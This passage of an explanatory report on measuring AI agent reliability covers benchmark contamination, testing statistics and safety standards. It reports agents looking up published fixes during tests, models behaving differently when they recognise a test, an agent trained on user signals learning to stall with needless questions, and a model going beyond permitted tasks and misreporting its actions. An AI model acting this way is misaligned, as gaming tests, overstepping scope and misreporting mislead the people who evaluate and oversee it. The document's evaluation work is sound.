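Although flawed tests lower benchmark scores, models score higher on tasks they have already seen. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

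A later score also raises the suspicion that a model had seen the answers. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page from a seller of AI coding services, lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 25, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI called flawed. The model may instead have worked out what the tests required from the surrounding code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

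OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Its 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code (Scale AI, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). GPT-5 had the highest score at launch, 23.3%, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Some of the faults can raise scores. In OpenAI's audit, the most common complaint from human reviewers, made about 9.4% of the tasks, was that the tests checked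 too little, which lets incomplete work pass.

Scale AI has since released a second version with 642 validated tasks, according to Morph. Other developers have built benchmarks from new tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark whose tasks maintainers choose by hand, and claims 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. That figure comes from Cognition's own analysis.

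### Finding the answer during the test

An agent can also look up a known answer during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, for the coding-tool company Cursor) examined this on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to known fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

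These figures also show that an agent may retrieve an answer it did not need. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score (63% of 87.1%), but blocking them lowered the score by only 14 points. If blocking did not affect its other successes, the agent could solve about three-quarters of the tasks it had solved with a retrieved fix without that fix. The effect of losing the fixes alone may be smaller than 14 points, because restricting internet access also blocks documentation that a developer could legitimately use.

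The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so the benchmark inflated some models' scores far more than others'. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but it also reported the largest drop for its own model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions.

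### Public code, private code and paid work

SWE-bench Pro also has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Models are unlikely to have seen this code because it is not on the public internet. The table compares public scores from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* with private scores relayed by Morph, for the four models that ran in the same harness on both sets. The margins of error combine the published margins for the two scores.

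| Model | Public code | Private code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

Three of the four drops are too large for chance to explain. But the private tasks differ in more than exposure, since a startup's code may be harder to understand than a well-documented open-source project. The comparison therefore can't show how much of each drop comes from prior exposure and how much from other differences between the tasks.

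Comparing scores from different runs can exaggerate the drop from public to private code. Morph lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on public code and 14.9% on private code, a gap of 27 points. In Scale AI's comparison at launch, the same model scored 23.1% and 14.9%, a gap of 8 points. The 41.8% comes from a later run, and the limit on agent turns varies from 50 to 250 across Scale's runs.

Even on private code, the agent gets a clearly defined task and an automatic test. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, METR can score every task automatically, and no task requires the agent to work with or compete against other agents.

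The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work outside programming. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, while leading models were passing over 70% of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the two scores reflects the index's stricter standard as well as its different tasks. Agents have improved considerably since then, so the 2.5% figure is out of date.

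### Tools and help from people

The harness alone can account for a large gap. Morph reports that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on SWE-bench Pro in its developer's harness and 41.0% in Scale's. Both scores may be correct, but the first is more relevant to a company that will use the developer's harness, provided that nothing in that harness gives the agent access to the answers. One way to check a developer's score is to reproduce it in the developer's harness, as the Center for AI Safety did with OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 before running its own evaluations for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

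Help from people can make a system more useful than its benchmark score suggests. METR estimated that the pull requests that passed the tests in its first study needed 26 minutes of further work on average. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per issue, so a developer who started from one of these pull requests might finish sooner. A benchmark that requires finished work would still score all of them as failures.

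Those 26 minutes exclude the time spent instructing the agent and working out what it had done. They are rough estimates by METR's staff, who could see the original solution. In a separate METR experiment, experienced developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. Help can therefore raise the success rate without saving time, so a company should measure both.

### Recognizing a test

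A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested how well models could distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Newer models may be better at it.

A model that recognizes a test creates a gap only if it then behaves differently. Suppose a refund agent breaks the shop's policy in 4% of cases, both in real use and in trials it doesn't recognize as tests, but in only 1% of the trials it does recognize. If it recognizes 40% of trials, the benchmark will show a violation rate of 2.8%. If it recognizes all of them, the benchmark will show 1%, even though the rate in use is 4%. Running more trials would not reveal the difference, because they would contain the same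 clues.

There is less evidence about how much behaviour changes in practice. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor developer Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment during training and then try tricks to get a higher reward, but he does not say how often this happens. Jain notes that blocking access to known answers would not prevent subtler changes in behaviour.

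### Measuring the gap directly

The most direct way to measure the gap is to estimate R and subtract it from B. Before release, a company can replay a random sample of past jobs on restored copies of its files and databases, as in the earlier check on simulated customers. If it scores the results with both an automatic grader and its own reviewers, it can separate the effect of its tasks from the effect of its standards. SWE-bench also replays old software issues, and its history shows why the company needs to hide the original solutions and accept good work that differs from them.

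A replay can't show how a customer would have reacted to a question that the human clerk never asked. It also leaves out the faults and unusual requests that have appeared since the recording.

Another method is to run the agent beside a human without letting its actions take effect. For example, a refund agent could receive 1,000 live requests and propose an action for each while a clerk handles them as usual. Suppose the two agree on 920, and a senior clerk reviews the other 80. The senior clerk finds that only the agent was right in 30, only the clerk was right in 40, and both were acceptable in 10. The agent appears to be right in 960 cases and the clerk in 970.

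The agent and the clerk can also agree and both be wrong. If the senior clerk checks 100 of the 920 agreed cases and finds two shared errors, there are probably about 18 among all 920. The agent's estimated success rate then falls from 96.0% to 94.2%, and the clerk's from 97.0% to 95.2%.

Having an agent propose actions while a human does the job works best as a test when the job consists of one decision. In a longer conversation, the customer replies to the human clerk's messages rather than the agent's, so the agent's later proposals don't build on its earlier ones. The problem is worse for a robot. Its control policy can compute a movement from live camera images while a person clears the table, but the test can't show whether the robot's grasp would have held.

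Staged release measures R under real conditions. The shop sends a small random share of requests to the agent, leaves the rest to clerks, and increases the agent's share only if its results are good enough. Random assignment prevents staff from giving the agent only the easy requests. The clerks receive the same mix of requests, so the shop can also tell whether a bad week was due to the agent or to unusually difficult requests.

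For example, an agent might succeed in 380 of 400 benchmark trials (95%) and 455 of 500 randomly assigned requests (91%). Treating the trials as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 500) = 1.7 percentage points

The gap is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 7.3. If the shop excludes large refunds from the first stage because mistakes would be too expensive, the 91% applies only to small refunds.

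The shop should have people judge a sample of the results rather than rely only on signals such as complaints. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* summarizes how Cursor trained its coding agent on signals from real users. After training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the agent had also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Training an agent on a measure can make that measure misleading in real use, as it can on a benchmark.

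### The same system on a benchmark and in use

METR comes closest to comparing a benchmark with actual use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet AI tools slowed developers down in an experiment that included many tasks of about that length. METR's first scoring study used 18 issues from projects in the same experiment. METR suggests that the contrast arises partly because AI work can pass tests but still need cleaning up.

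This comparison still does not measure B − R for one system. The developers worked with AI tools interactively, whereas METR's agent worked alone. The experiment also measured how long the work took, not how often the AI succeeded. A proper comparison would run the same model in the same harness on a benchmark and on a random sample of real jobs, with people grading both by the same standard.

Robotics appears to lack even a comparison as indirect as METR's. No published study seems to have scored a robot policy on a standard benchmark and then recorded the same policy's success rate over a period of commercial use. Comparisons between simulated and physical trials don't provide this information, because researchers choose the tasks and starting positions in the physical trials too. A canteen that wants to know how far a robot's benchmark score overstates its performance would have to measure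 the difference itself.

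## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose a canteen runs its robot on a random sample of real jobs and sees no failures. The failure rate is probably low, but the canteen still needs to know how low a rate it can claim. If the robot fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

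upper bound ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the canteen can claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 clean trials, and claiming at most one failure in a million takes about 3 million. At the pace of Pantograph's six robots, 3,000 trials would take four weeks and 3 million would take 77 years. For a software agent, at ShellBench's average of $1.10 per attempt with Astra, the same tests would cost $3,300 and $3.3 million, not including grading.

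### What one failure does

| Failures in n trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to claim 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10,510 |

One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.16%. The tester could run another 1,740 trials and claim 99.9% reliability if they all finished without a failure, but deciding this only after seeing the first failure makes the test easier to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a 7.6% chance if the extension is allowed. The tester should therefore choose the rule in advance, as with the sequential tests described earlier.

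Good systems can also miss the standard by bad luck. A robot that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a tenth of the target failure rate, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

### Driverless cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

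A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. They conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before release. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to the distance in their first calculation, but the cars drove most of those miles in public service.

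Aircraft software has even stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

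Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether reliability growth models could shorten testing. These models predict a program's failure rate from how fast it has fallen as developers fixed bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take an average of 340,000 years of testing.

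Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, in a precise mathematical sense. After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, this observer should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failing, the observer would therefore first need to see it do so for a billion hours.

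These arguments concern extremely low failure rates. A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), rejects the idea of a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. For a shop's refund agent, failing less than once in 1,000 requests is a realistic target.

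#### Testing faster than real time

A refund agent is also easier to test than a flight computer because testers can send it requests faster than customers do. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, testers could reach the aircraft target in 1.32 years. Flight controls already receive about ten inputs per second in use, so faster testing saves almost no time. A shop with 200 refund requests a day would need 41 years to receive 3 million, but a tester could get through them sooner by running many copies of the agent at once.

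Grading then becomes the main difficulty. If a grader misses half of all failures, 3 million trials without a recorded failure support a bound of two in a million instead of one in a million. If it also wrongly fails one good trial in 10,000, people will have about 300 false alarms to check. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that as computers make simulated trials cheap, the trustworthiness of the test software and the grader limits the reliability that testers can claim.

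### Three premises

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's summary of the calculation for driverless cars, which begins by "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". For AI models, inferring a low failure rate from a clean record depends on three premises.

**The trials are independent.** Repeated attempts at the same request can add little information, as in the earlier example of 70 trials at seven tasks. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of 30 attempts at each of 100 requests. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given request, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

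**The conditions are representative.** If a test leaves out the kinds of request that make up 1% of real use, the agent might fail at all of them. No number of failure-free trials on the other 99% can bring the bound below 1%. To claim one failure in a million, a tester must leave out less than a millionth of real use. Littlewood and Strigini report that predictions from representative tests have proved accurate in later operation, but they know of no way to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another.

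Customers can also change their behaviour in response to the agent. If some discover a phrase that makes it approve refunds against the policy, they will use that phrase far more often than it appeared in the test.

**The system stays the same.** Of these premises, this is the one current AI models fit least well. If a shop with 200 refunds a day switches to a new version of its model every 75 days, it handles 15,000 refunds with each version. Even with no failures, it can't show that the current version's failure rate is below one in 5,000. Changes to the harness or the shop's tools can further shorten the time during which the system stays the same.

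Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much this could reduce reliability. They therefore call for a long period of failure-free operation after each fix. A new model can change an agent's behaviour on every request, so the case for restarting the test is stronger. Keeping an old version in service gives more time to test it, but only for as long as the supplier supports it.

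### Searching for failures and reweighting them

Testers can run fewer trials by concentrating on conditions likely to cause failures. They then weight each result by how common its condition is in use, as in the formula for deployed reliability.

Suppose the shop's payment service times out during one refund in 1,000, and the agent then pays the customer twice in 20% of cases. Timeouts add 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. In 10,000 ordinary trials, the shop would see about ten timeouts and two double payments. If it forces a timeout in each of 500 trials, it will see about 100 double payments and can measure the 20% rate to within 3.5 percentage points. It would take about 625,000 ordinary trials to measure the timeouts' contribution to the overall failure rate with the same relative precision.

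The saving depends on knowing how often timeouts occur. If the real share is one in 200, the contribution is five times as large, and the 500 trials can't reveal the mistake. They also don't measure failures with other causes, so the shop has to look for those separately.

An automated search for failures may turn up one caused by a request so strange that no customer would send it. This shows that the failure is possible, but calculating a failure rate also requires an estimate of how often such requests occur.

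### Using prior evidence

It would be odd to treat a new version of a model as if nobody knew anything about it. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the evaluator believes about the failure rate before the test. In the simplest case, the prior counts as m extra trials without a failure, and a clean test of n trials gives

upper bound ≈ 3 / (m + n)

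If the shop counts its experience with the previous version as 2,000 clean trials, it needs only 1,000 new ones to claim 99.9% reliability. But it can't use the formula to check whether 2,000 is reasonable, and if the update introduced a fault, the correct number might be zero.

When the target failure rate is very low, confidence that a system meets it has to come almost entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failing. That person essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

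A good record of past projects provides only limited evidence that the next version will be reliable. If a developer's last ten versions all met the target, and the evaluator had no earlier opinion about the developer, the estimated chance that the next version will meet it is 11/12, or 92%. This estimate assumes that the new version is similar enough to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

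### Extrapolating from near-failures

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Two queries may both have produced only safe responses, even though the chance of an unwanted response is one in a billion for the first and one in 1,000 for the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to recover this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response will show the unwanted behaviour.

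The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and fits a line that predicts how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the value that only one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k come from the fitted line. In an invented example, Q is 10⁻⁶ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, Q will be about 0.2% for one query in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore give warning of a dangerous query that it didn't contain.

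To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Anthropic models, they used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of responses.

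Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler statistical method. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method's forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time.

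These results support using the method as an early warning, but not as proof of a particular failure rate. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while commercial models process billions. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and later queries from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users change their behaviour.

The method would also be harder to apply to a refund agent, because a failure may consist of several tool calls in the wrong order, and no single probability covers them all. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses per query, and the forecasts remained accurate. At that rate, 1,000 refund requests would need 100,000 trials, far more than the rule of three requires for a claim of 99.9% reliability. The method would save trials only for a much stricter target.

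### Numerical targets in safety standards

A company can set its target failure rate from the number of failures it will accept. If a shop handles 73,000 refunds a year and will tolerate one payment to a stranger in that time, its target is one in 73,000, which takes 219,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours follows similar reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini note that this limit implies about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

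The international standard IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For each level, it sets one failure limit for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for those in frequent or continuous use. The table lists these limits and how much failure-free testing the rule of three would require for each.

| Level | Failures each time the function has to act | Clean trials | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time |
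|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

The manufacturer of the table-clearing arm could assign such a level to the separate controller that stops the arm when someone comes too close. That controller is much simpler than the robot policy and doesn't change when the policy does. The policy could then have a looser target for dangerous movements, as long as the controller works independently of it.

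According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at safety integrity level (SIL) 4 but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The standard therefore also prescribes development practices, which get stricter at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable in principle but object that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable system, and that there is little hard evidence of how much each practice helps.

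### Safety cases and legal duties

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires the developer to make a safety case instead of setting a failure rate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the canteen's arm, the claim that it won't injure diners might depend on smaller claims that can each be tested separately: the sensors detect people, the arm stops in time, and the gripper can't exceed a force limit.

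Under the standard, the developer should also monitor whether these claims remain true in use. If the developer assumed one near miss in 500 hours and the canteen records five in that time, the developer has to revise the safety case before anyone gets hurt. After an update, the developer can work out which claims it affects instead of discarding all the earlier evidence. A safety case can still omit a hazard that nobody thought of, so its quality depends on the people who write and review it.

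Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article doesn't define an appropriate level, so a provider has to justify its own target. After a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category.

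The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework uses the engineering definition of reliability and recommends testing before deployment and regularly during use. A NIST draft from January 2026 gives more specific advice on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks for language models. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate.

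### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers of general-purpose models therefore set most of their own release standards. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back and did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

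The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes it as better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A benchmark that measured only success rate could have made GPT-6.1 look like an improvement. An evaluator who used the previous version's record to predict how well GPT-6.1 would stay within scope would also have been too optimistic.

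Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, after working on stronger safeguards. Neither Bloomberg nor Rai gives a rate of unauthorized actions or the maximum rate OpenAI would accept, so other developers can't use the decision as a numerical standard.

Deciding to hold a model back can take far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. Suppose the limit is one unauthorized action in 1,000 trials. If a model takes two in the first 300, the tester has good evidence that it exceeds the limit, because a model exactly at the limit would take two or more in 300 trials less than 4% of the time. Showing that its successor meets the limit would take 3,000 trials with no unauthorized actions.
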